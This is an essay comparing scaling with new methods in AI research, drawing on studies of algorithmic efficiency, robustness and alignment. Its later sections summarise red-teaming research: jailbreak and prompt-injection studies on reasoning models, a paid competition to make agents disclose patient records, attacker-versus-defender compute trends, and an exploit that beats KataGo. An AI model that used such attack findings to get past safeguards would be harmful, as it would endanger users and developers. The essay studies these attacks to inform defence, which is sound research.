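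The 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation, and no pair of models in the data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, also objects that the fit treats all laboratories as having equally good methods at any given time. Some are ahead, and companies choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. If companies with better methods use more data, the fit attributes some of the gain from methods to data and underestimates progress. If they use less data because they are already ahead, the fit overestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

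The estimate may be too high, because controlled experiments give an exponent for data of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. Taken at face value, this gap means that Ho and colleagues overstated the growth rate ninefold. Growth compounds, so if the same correction applied throughout, the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about threefold (the ninth root of 22,000). Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The full correction is probably too large, because later experiments directly measured gains of more than threefold.

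Anson Ho returned to the subject in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and called this objection potentially devastating. The estimates he found for yearly efficiency gains in pre-training ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold, including their error bars. His best guess, counting post-training as well, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. He also doubts that most of this comes from better algorithms. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs don't look that different.

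He thinks better training data explains much of the gain. Some of the gain may also depend on earlier scaling. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. A distilled version of BERT kept 97% of the original's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute, but only because Google had already trained BERT. The usual accounting leaves out the compute used for that earlier training.

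Agreement between estimates can be misleading too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that put the halving time at six to eight months, and argues that the match is a coincidence. Two concern the cost of training, while the third concerns the cost of running a model, which distillation has reduced. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models directly, but the estimates again vary widely, and the data are too sparse to show whether a method's gain depends on the amount of compute, so answering that question required experiments.

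### Rebuilding the gain by experiment

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain one innovation at a time. They began with ablations, replacing one part of a working model with an older version and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach a target loss. They used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and a target loss of 5.3, which every version could reach.

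Most innovations gave small gains. A newer activation function (the simple calculation each node applies to its input) gave a gain of 1.17. A newer way of encoding each token's position in the text gave 1.44, and newer schedules for changing the size of the training steps gave less than 1.05. One of the larger gains, 1.87, came from moving the normalisation steps, which keep the numbers inside the network in a manageable range.

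Multiplying these gains together exaggerates their combined effect. Based on the separate results, reverting four parts at once should have raised the compute needed about 3.5-fold, but when Gundlach and colleagues reverted all four, it rose only 1.33-fold. They suggest that an old part works worse in a new model than it did among the parts it was designed for.

At this scale, their modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM. They added estimates from other papers of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens:

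7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76

That was still about 290 times smaller than the gain they were looking for.

They then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gain grew with compute. The Transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 20.5 million. For an LSTM and a Transformer built in the style of 2017, they fitted these curves to the lowest loss reached with compute C:

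LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

The exponents look similar, but the difference matters more and more as compute grows. At 10^16 FLOP, which is within the range of the experiments, these formulas imply that an LSTM needs about 14 times as much compute to match the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a leading model in 2023 on the trend they used. The Transformer's predicted loss there is 2.71. An LSTM would need 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to reach it, or about 1,400 times as much. (The formulas use rounded constants, and the paper's own figure is 1,309.)

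Gundlach and colleagues divide this gain into two parts, because developers for a while followed mistaken advice on how to train Transformers. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a scaling law that put most additional compute into larger models. For a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their law gives about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion training tokens, while the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives about 10 billion parameters and 210 billion tokens. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a run following Kaplan's law needs 3.7 times as much compute as a properly balanced one to reach the same loss. The rest of the gain, a factor of about 352, comes from replacing the LSTM with a Transformer trained according to Kaplan's law.

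| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the total in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Innovations whose gain doesn't depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

For example, the Transformer's share is ln 352 / ln 3,360 = 5.86 / 8.12 = 72%. The two changes that depend on scale make up 88%. The total of 3,360 is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, other innovations or errors in their extrapolation might explain the rest.

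These results depend on extrapolating about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, to a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, with the curves held in place at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could range from 485 to 35,860.

The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, whereas the field spent years learning how to scale Transformers. LSTMs might have done better with as much attention, so the figure of 352 may partly reflect where researchers chose to work. But the models processed only 128 tokens at a time, and Transformers may have a bigger advantage on longer passages.

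Ho and colleagues estimated the Transformer's gain at only a factor of 7.2, with a confidence interval of 3.3 to 45.7. Their method assumed that switching to a Transformer reduces the loss by the same percentage at every scale, so it could not detect an advantage that grows with compute.

### One large gain and many small ones

Critics of scaling can cite these results. One change of architecture contributed far more than everything else Gundlach and colleagues measured, and most later refinements added little. Another gain that large may require another new architecture, and Gundlach and colleagues conclude much the same.

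Patel and Han (2026) also found small gains from refining the Transformer. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, they took a published model recipe and a public dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Six years of better recipes gave a gain of 3.7, while six years of better data gave a gain of 12. They covered only public work and judged the models on fairly easy benchmarks. If the pattern holds more widely, people who collect and filter text have contributed more to efficiency since 2019 than people who adjust model design. Critics rarely mention data work when they say where they want talent to go.

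Defenders of scaling research can answer, in line with Sutton's bitter lesson, that the Transformer's large gain needed scale. By the formulas above, the architecture gave a 14-fold gain in small experiments and a 1,400-fold gain with a 2023 budget. Most of that benefit would not exist if nobody had paid for the larger runs and made them work.

The Chinchilla correction also supports the case for scaling research. It came from Hoffmann and colleagues' work on scaling, and it reduced the compute needed for training severalfold without changing the architecture. That is a larger gain than most of the architectural refinements achieved.

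Patel and Han warn against judging model research only by the compute it saves. As models grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out, and some calculations become too slow. Much of the work on model design since 2019 has solved such problems, so its main benefit has been to make larger runs possible. Comparing two designs at the same small scale won't measure that benefit.

Methods can also appear to improve when nobody is inventing anything. Gundlach and colleagues describe a company that trains ever larger versions of one mixture-of-experts Transformer. The gain from its method appears to grow by about 63% a year when each version is compared with an LSTM, but stays constant at twofold when the comparison is with an ordinary Transformer. Some of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues attributed to methods may therefore have come from scaling up a method that already existed.

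These studies don't measure the return on a researcher's time. The Transformer's gain came from an idea that worked, and the studies leave out the people who spent the same years on architectures that failed. If a thousand people looked for a better architecture and one group found it, the average return could still have been excellent, but a critic would need to know that average to recommend that a student take the same risk today.

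### Breakthroughs on a few chips

Researchers who move to architecture work may not need enormous computers to show that a new idea is valuable. Sutskever gave Patel three examples. AlexNet used two graphics chips. No experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64 chips, which he reckons equal about two of today's. He added that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was arguably not the most compute-heavy project in the world either.

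The scaling experiments partly support his view. A 14-fold advantage is easy to see on a small budget. Researchers can also check whether an advantage grows with scale by training several small models of different sizes, as Gundlach and colleagues did. Their final experiments took three days on eight older-generation chips, which many university groups could manage.

It is hard to know which methods that work on small models will also work on large ones. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other methods may work only at large scale. Anson Ho thinks that training GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, though the same idea became very valuable with models the size of GPT-4. Gundlach and colleagues say some methods might even make small models worse and large ones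 better. A student with two chips, who could test such a method only on small models, would reasonably abandon it.

### What one more researcher adds

If the most informative experiments are large, another researcher may add little without more compute. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, so extra people can make up for a shortage of compute, perhaps by designing better small experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and at 0 extra people achieve nothing without more compute.

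For example, suppose a company relies equally on people and compute and doubles its research staff without buying any chips. Its effective research effort rises by 47% if σ = 2.58 but doesn't rise at all if σ = 0.

Both values come from the main attempt to measure σ for AI research, Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to study how compute per employee changed as the price of compute fell relative to salaries. When they measured compute in FLOP, they got σ = 2.58. When they measured it by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading models, they got −0.10. σ can't be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

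The results differ because computation became much cheaper, but the leading models grew even faster than its price fell. As the price fell relative to salaries, companies bought far more computation, which suggests that compute can replace people. But an experiment near the size of the leading models became more expensive relative to a salary, and companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they needed such experiments.

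The second estimate has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This effectively assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Their staff figures also don't separate researchers from operations and product staff.

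Later work has not settled the matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes labour and experimental compute among several possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) says experimental compute could strongly complement research labour, but its model omits this bottleneck.

If researchers and compute are complements, critics are right that one more person adds little to a scaling team while the supply of chips stays fixed, but one more person testing new architectures on the same chips also adds little. The shortage of chips is an even bigger problem for a researcher who leaves for somewhere with fewer of them. Patel mentioned public estimates that OpenAI spends $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, which is more than SSI had raised in total. Leaving would help most if the researcher's new work needed little compute.

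If research talent can substitute for compute, a clever researcher with few chips could make a lot of progress by choosing her experiments well. That makes leaving a scaling team more attractive, but the same skill would also make her more valuable if she stayed.

Whitfill and Wu's model treats all researchers as the same, but they plainly differ. When Patel asked Sutskever what copies of him would add, Sutskever said he expected diminishing returns, because "you want people who think differently." A company with two hundred people who share the same training and assumptions might therefore gain more from one outsider than from ten more people like them. This supports the complaint about monoculture, but the outsider could still work on scaling.

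### Whether reasoning models are a new method

Most of these estimates cover pre-training, but Patel and Han say many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning. Developers have used it to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Whether recent progress supports the case for scaling or for new methods depends partly on how one classifies these models.

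Epoch AI counts the first of them as progress in software, along with the step from the LSTM to the Transformer. It also lists a 2025 estimate by Anson Ho and Arden Berg that early reasoning models did as well on science and maths benchmarks as conventional models with roughly ten times the training compute. At the threefold annual improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, this one change equals about two years of progress. However, the tenfold figure doesn't include running costs, which are considerably higher for reasoning models.

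SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* presents the same period as a success for scaling. It reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, so all of OpenAI's gains for 18 months came from post-training and more compute for reinforcement learning. Sutskever told Patel that companies now seem to use more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training, though he was going by what people said on Twitter.

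Anson Ho says models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data probably explains this. That data can include the practice tasks companies build for reinforcement learning. He also says too few figures on post-training compute are public to work out a reliable trend, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better tasks and how much from longer training.

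If scaling means adding compute while the method stays largely the same, then teaching a language model to reason by rewarding correct answers was a new method, and spending more compute on it afterwards was scaling. The Transformer had a similar history. One group found a better method, and others then made it far more valuable by using it in larger training runs.

A company known for scaling developed one of the most valuable recent methods, which makes it harder to argue that scaling left no room for new ideas. Critics can reply that the method was only a modest change from existing work, since it kept the Transformer and the pre-trained language model and added a kind of training that researchers had used for decades. A company that already owned a large language model had much more reason to look for improvements of that kind than for a method that would make the model obsolete.

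## Experiments on whether larger models are more robust

Compute-equivalent gain misses methods that make models more dependable on unfamiliar or hostile inputs but no better on the standard test. Critics worry that scaling has left too few researchers working on such methods. But if models become more robust just by getting larger, then work on scaling also improves robustness, and the shortage does little harm. Researchers have tested this by comparing models of different sizes, and the results depend heavily on the kind of robustness.

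### Unfamiliar pictures

An image classifier can do well on one set of photographs and noticeably worse on another that people find just as easy. Researchers call this a natural distribution shift if the difference arises from how someone collected the pictures, not from deliberate changes to them. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 classifiers in 213 conditions. Models that scored higher on the standard ImageNet test usually did better on new photographs too. To find out whether anything else helped, Taori and colleagues measured what they call effective robustness:

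ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the new pictures, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy on the new pictures expected of an ordinary model with the same standard score. Suppose ordinary models that score 80% on the standard test get 68% of the new pictures right, and those that score 90% get 80% right. A model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the new pictures has an effective robustness of 7 points. One that scores 90% and 76% has an effective robustness of −4 points, even though it gets slightly more of the new pictures right.

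The collection included 86 models whose developers had tried to make them robust, but most of these attempts did little to improve robustness to natural shifts. Robustness to artificial blur, noise and similar damage correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on a re-collected version of the ImageNet test. For robustness to adversarial changes, the correlation was about zero.

The only approach that helped with several natural shifts was training on larger and more varied datasets, and it didn't help much. In the best case, a model that would normally have lost 8.6 percentage points on the re-collected test lost 7.5. That model was trained on a Google collection of 300 million pictures, but another model trained on the same collection had no effective robustness. Some specialised techniques worked on a test of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, where one adversarially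 trained model gained 22.7 points and more data produced gains of up to 29.1 points.

This is a problem for critics of scaling, because most of the dedicated robustness work had failed on realistic pictures. The measure also favours the critics, since it leaves out any improvement that comes with higher ordinary accuracy. Someone who just wants the right answer would choose a model that gets 76% of the new pictures right over one that gets 75%.

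A much larger improvement came in 2021 with CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from 400 million pictures and their accompanying text on the web. Most earlier models lost about 12 points on the re-collected ImageNet test, but CLIP lost only 6. CLIP differed from those models in several ways, so *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of the improvement, including the number of training pictures, their variety and the use of text.

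To isolate the effect of text, researchers recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet pictures, then trained one model on the captions and another on the usual category labels. The captions didn't make the model more robust. The number of pictures didn't explain CLIP's robustness either, because in earlier experiments, removing training pictures at random lowered accuracy without changing effective robustness. CLIP's developers had already found that its size and architecture made no difference. That left the variety of the training pictures as the main cause.

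*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examined what this variety contributed. The researchers sorted pictures from the web into photographs and renditions, such as sketches and clip art, then trained a CLIP model on 57 million photographs alone. It classified 18% of renditions correctly, compared with 40% for a model trained on 57 million pictures chosen at random from the same web collection. When they replaced 13 million of the photographs with renditions, the score rose to 41%. The relative gap between the photograph-only models and the others hardly changed as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million pictures.

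CLIP was therefore good at recognising drawings largely because it had been trained on so many of them. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that CLIP models generalised better to kinds of picture missing from their training data after training on several other kinds than after training on photographs alone.

A defender of scaling can accept all of this. The web contains almost every kind of picture that people commonly make, and collecting an enormous number of them is the easiest way to get that variety. On this view, the people who assembled web datasets did more for robustness to natural shifts than most of the people who set out to improve it. Collecting more pictures helps less when very few suitable ones exist, as with a very rare disease.

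### Misleading cues

Large datasets also contain misleading patterns. Most cows in photographs stand in fields, so a model may learn to recognise the field and miss a cow on a beach. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 publicly available CLIP-type models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. Besides ImageNet, they used a hair-colour test in which most blonde people are women, and a car-type test in which both the background and a nearby object can suggest the wrong answer. For the hair and car tests, they recorded each model's accuracy on the group of pictures where it was least accurate.

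The table gives rank correlations. A value of 1 means that the model with more parameters or training images always did better, and 0 means there was no such tendency.

| | ImageNet | One misleading cue | Two misleading cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training pictures | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models are often trained on more data too, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. On average, the larger ones did 2.6 points better on ImageNet, but 0.6 points worse with one misleading cue and 4.2 points worse with two. The 4.2-point drop doesn't show that size reliably does harm, since the larger model did better in 12 of the comparisons and the smaller one did better in 13.

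How developers chose the data mattered more. Models trained on a filtered dataset of about 2 billion pictures averaged 79% on the test with two cues, compared with 54% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of 2.5 billion. The two groups may also have differed in design, but when Sarridis and colleagues compared models of the same family, those trained on curated and larger datasets again tended to do better.

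A company that chose among these models by their ImageNet scores could easily pick one that handles misleading cues badly. Three models that scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet scored 31%, 74% and 86% on the test with two misleading cues.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on 124 misleading patterns. Even the most advanced models often relied on these patterns. Extra training on artificial examples helped with patterns the models had not seen before, but it lowered their overall performance. A robustness researcher might find a way to avoid that drop, but a team whose managers judge it by the overall score has good reason not to use the technique.

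### Pictures altered to deceive

An adversary looks for the inputs on which a model is weakest, so average performance may be a poor guide to how well the model resists attack. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack a model during training and teach it to give the right answer anyway. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied how much additional compute can improve this defence.

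Bartoldson and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, such as frogs and ships. The best classifiers get nearly all of the original pictures right, but the previous record on adversarially altered ones was 71%. The team trained models with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million artificial pictures, then fitted a version of the Chinchilla scaling law with extra terms for picture quality.

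Their scaling law showed that a leading earlier model, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training budget. A model with 79 million parameters beat it using the same compute. A bigger training run then raised the record to 74%. In this case, research on scaling laws directly improved robustness.

The same law predicts that accuracy will level off at about 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10^30 FLOP, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore conclude that meaningful progress requires more efficient training algorithms and better architectures, which is what critics of scaling want people to work on.

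They also investigated why even unlimited compute would leave so many pictures misclassified. Three members of the team and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled the record-breaking model. From their answers, Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 pictures invalid because the alterations had made the original object unclear or turned it into something else. Without these, the model's score rises to 79%, and the estimate for people is 96%. Three people from one laboratory are a small sample, but they found a fault in the test that a larger model could not have fixed.

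More compute has also improved robustness on harder images. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites a project that adversarially trained a model with about a billion parameters on some 5 billion examples. Its accuracy on altered ImageNet images was 71%, more than ten points above earlier work. According to the paper, larger pre-training runs without adversarial training have improved adversarial robustness little, if at all.

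### Attacks on language models

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) is one of the most direct tests of whether larger language models resist attacks better. It covers ten Pythia models, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and several Qwen models with up to 14 billion. Most of the tasks were simple classification problems, such as recognising spam, because even the small models could do them and it was clear when an attack had worked.

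Before any training against attacks, larger models were often but not always more robust. When the models had to judge whether film reviews were positive, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on the spam task, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size consistently helped when Qwen models had to refuse harmful requests. Howe and colleagues think this was because the Qwen models in that task had already received safety training, which larger models learn from more efficiently.

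Adversarial training worked more reliably. On several tasks, five rounds of it cut the attackers' success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but more compute in total.

Attackers can also spend more. Let D be the compute that a developer spends on adversarial training, and A the compute an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. For a given model size, the trend that Howe and colleagues found on the spam task has the form

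A = k × D^s

with s below 1. If s were 0.5, for example, a developer who spent four times as much would only double the attacker's costs. When both sides double their spending, the attacker therefore gains.

Larger models had a higher k, so the same amount of compute used for defence meant that attacking them took more compute. If that continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would take more compute than defending it. Size seems to help the defender, but only when combined with adversarial training, and the defender's eventual advantage is extrapolated from models much smaller than today's leading ones. The extrapolation also assumes that the developer has prepared for roughly the right kind of attack. Howe and colleagues found that larger models coped better with attacks that differed slightly from those in training, but no model reliably resisted attacks that differed more.

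Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI studied run-time compute instead. They let two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, think for longer, without training them to resist the attacks in the study. Attackers' success rates often fell towards zero on tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic, and when a model had to find information on a web page containing hostile instructions. Longer reasoning helped much less where the rules were ambiguous, because attackers could reword a request until answering it arguably broke no rule.

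Zaremba and colleagues also had forty people try to make o1-preview break OpenAI's content rules. Attackers needed an average of 11 attempts to succeed at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest, so more reasoning made the model harder to break but did not stop patient attackers. When the researchers reused successful attacks at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

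Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that smaller, openly available models can also benefit from longer reasoning. But when the intermediate reasoning steps were exposed, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. Whether the extra compute protects a system can therefore depend on how the developer deploys it.

Longer reasoning also protects models less against altered pictures. In OpenAI's study, such pictures fooled a version of o1 46% of the time, and 39% of the time with the most reasoning tested. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, suggest that a model can resist an attack by reasoning only if it can still understand the input and follow its instructions.

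To test this, they compared three related vision-language models, one with little or no adversarial training, one with a moderate amount and one with extensive training. They told each model to ignore misleading text in a picture while an attacker tried to make it repeat that text. The instruction made the first model easier to fool, made little difference to the second and greatly helped the third. McDonald and colleagues also adversarially trained the image-processing part of a reasoning model that had gained little from thinking longer. After that, longer reasoning made the model significantly more robust. Differences in model size did not explain their results.

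If they are right, robustness work makes compute more valuable. A company that plans to spend heavily on longer reasoning would have good reason to hire people who can make its models more robust first.

All these experiments used attacks or attackers that the researchers had chosen. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition that offered money to anyone who could make AI agents break their rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. Strangers competing for money may think of attacks that a developer has missed. But testing finished products this way is less useful for isolating the effect of size, because the products also differ in their training and safeguards.

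### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go is a cleaner test of whether very capable systems become robust. Its rules are exact, the winner is clear, and a program can generate as much practice as it needs by playing against itself. KataGo, the most capable open-source Go program, is superhuman, yet researchers who searched for its weaknesses found a strategy that beats it in 97% of games.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports an attempt to fix this, partly by changing the architecture. The experimenters replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining local patterns, with a vision transformer, a version of the Transformer for images. Earlier research had found vision transformers modestly more robust at classifying pictures. The new program became superhuman, but it took longer to train and was weaker than the original when both had the same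 compute for each move. Adversaries could still defeat it, and they also beat the other defences. Another group combined the two designs and got a program that was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size, but still vulnerable.

Superhuman skill didn't make these Go programs robust, so anyone who expects scaling to remove the weaknesses of language models needs a reason to think those models will turn out differently. But Go doesn't give critics of scaling much support either, because people worked on both robustness and architecture and still didn't solve the problem.

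Trying one different network leaves most other ideas untested. Training methods with several competing agents may be more robust, and researchers have scaled one such method to Stratego, a board game with far more possible lines of play than Go. But anyone who wants more people to look for new architectures should be able to explain why a particular design would be harder to exploit.

### Safety scores and general ability

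*Safetywashing* (2024) offers a way to identify the problems that scaling already addresses. It compares dozens of models' scores on AI safety benchmarks with their general abilities and training compute. Many safety scores correlate strongly with both. The title refers to presenting such gains in ability as progress on safety. The paper proposes that safety research should pursue goals that experiments can separate from general improvements in ability.

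This suggests a rough rule for allocating researchers. If scores on a problem rise whenever models become more capable, scaling researchers are already helping, and a specialist may add little. If scores stay flat or fall, the problem probably needs direct work. Zaremba and colleagues cite an example of the second kind from the same research, in which pre-training compute correlated negatively with resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules). The test with two misleading cues would also qualify, since its correlation with model size was only 0.05.

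The rule can fail because companies with large models may also employ many safety researchers, whose work could partly explain why a safety score rises with general ability. Howe and colleagues found that size helped most consistently in models that had already received safety training, which suggests how this might happen. If a company saw the high correlation and moved its safety staff to other projects, its later models might stop improving on safety.

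A high correlation also doesn't mean that the problem is nearly solved. Suppose the success rate of attacks falls from 40% to 20% to 10% across three increasingly capable models. Robustness would correlate perfectly with ability, but few people would accept a 10% rate in a model that manages their bank accounts.

### Accuracy and reliability in agents

Agents, which carry out tasks by using software and websites, can also fail when nobody is attacking them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates reliability into four parts: behaving consistently, handling small changes, predicting when failure is likely, and limiting the damage when something goes wrong. It proposes twelve measures of these parts that don't depend on how many tasks the agent completes.

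Suppose two agents each average 80% success. One always completes the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, while the other has an 80% chance of completing any task on each attempt. A benchmark that reports only average success gives them the same score. But if a company runs every task five times, the first agent succeeds all five times on 80% of the tasks, and the second does so on about 33% (0.8^5).

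Which agent is better depends on the user. Users who can check the work may prefer the second, because it has a 99% chance of completing a task at least once in three tries. Users who leave an agent unattended would probably prefer the first, since they can learn which tasks not to give it.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found that overall reliability improved minimally over 24 months of model releases and lagged behind the gains in accuracy. The paper appeared in February 2026, so newer models may do better. The result also can't show that more reliability researchers would have helped. Developers may have put little effort into reliability because most agent benchmarks report only average success. That would support the critics' complaint about benchmarks, but a company could respond by giving its existing staff a different target, without moving anyone to another field.

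### Problems that need their own researchers

The case for robustness specialists is weakest for ordinary variation in images. Training on broader data made models more robust to it than most techniques designed for that purpose did, and the people who collect and filter data often work on scaling already.

Misleading cues and unreliable agents are better candidates, because gains in size or accuracy haven't consistently fixed them. Studying them can also be cheap. Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 models on one consumer graphics card, so a researcher who left a large company could do similar work without its chips.

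Deliberate attacks are the robustness problem that most clearly needs dedicated researchers, because attackers adapt and making models larger hasn't been enough to stop them. But adversarial training takes a lot of compute, and the trends Howe and colleagues found suggest that it may be most effective in large models. A specialist who wants to protect the leading systems may therefore achieve more by working at one of the companies that build them than by leaving, provided that her managers let her work on robustness.

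It is harder to know how much she would achieve. Zaremba and colleagues quote a 2024 talk in which Carlini said of his own field, adversarial examples, that "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". That is too harsh on adversarial training, which does reduce the success of known attacks. But the field already gets a lot of attention, at over 900 papers a year, and it may need better ideas more than extra people.

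## Alignment work, and failures in deployed systems

Scaling might draw researchers away from alignment, but it also produces systems for them to align. Much of the success of the best-known alignment method came from a company that was building ever larger language models, and the method made those models more useful to paying customers. Its history is evidence about both what alignment researchers can add and whether they need large models to do it.

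### A small model that people preferred

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and had learned to predict the next token in text from the web. That isn't the same as doing what a user asks. Given a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced more requests for stories. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI's alignment team, with about 40 contractors, trained it to carry out requests instead:

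1. Contractors wrote good answers to requests, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 requests.
2. For about 33,000 requests, contractors ranked several answers from the model. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict which answers they would prefer.
3. The language model answered another set of about 31,000 requests. The reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made the high-scoring kind more likely.

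The reward model gives each answer a score r, and treats the chance that a contractor prefers answer A to answer B as

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The predicted chance is 73% if A scores one point more than B, and 88% if it scores two points more. Once trained, the reward model can score any number of new answers without a contractor having to read them.

OpenAI named the resulting models InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. They preferred the full-size version's answers to the original's in 85% of comparisons. On tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The final training of the full-size version took 1.6% as much compute as GPT-3's pre-training.

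This was alignment work because it mainly changed how the model used abilities it already had. GPT-3 could often do the same tasks if the user worded the request carefully. For customers, it was also a gain in capability, because they got useful answers more often. Estimates of progress based on how well models predict the next token would miss most of this gain.

The small model wasn't better at everything, though. People judged it on the kind of request OpenAI's customers sent, and human-feedback training at first made the models worse at some public tests of reading and translation. Ouyang and colleagues call this an alignment tax, and they removed most of it by mixing in ordinary pre-training. A model that follows instructions well can also do more harm. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT wrote much more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

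Critics of scaling can cite several of these results. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that, at the time, spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for their customers' tasks. They also trained two versions of GPT-3, each on a large collection of public benchmark tasks. Both lost about 70% of comparisons against a version trained only to imitate the contractors, whereas InstructGPT won 73%. Classification and question answering, which are easy to score, made up less than a fifth of what customers wanted.

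However, the team compared its spending on compute and data, not what an extra researcher would have achieved, and it was judging its own method. That method also depended on GPT-3 having already been built.

### Whether alignment research needs capable models

Researchers first developed training on human feedback using simulated robots and Atari games, so the basic idea didn't require a giant model. But Ouyang and colleagues chose to improve the alignment of existing systems, including some of the largest language models of the time, instead of theorising about systems that didn't exist. They describe earlier alignment research as rather abstract, much of it about theory or small artificial problems, and say real systems give much clearer feedback about what works. They admit their approach doesn't directly address problems that will arise only in systems more capable than people.

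*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives another reason to study capable models. Some failures are so minor in weaker models that nobody builds a test for them, but they could become dangerous in a more capable successor. On this view, scaling work produces the models that alignment researchers study.

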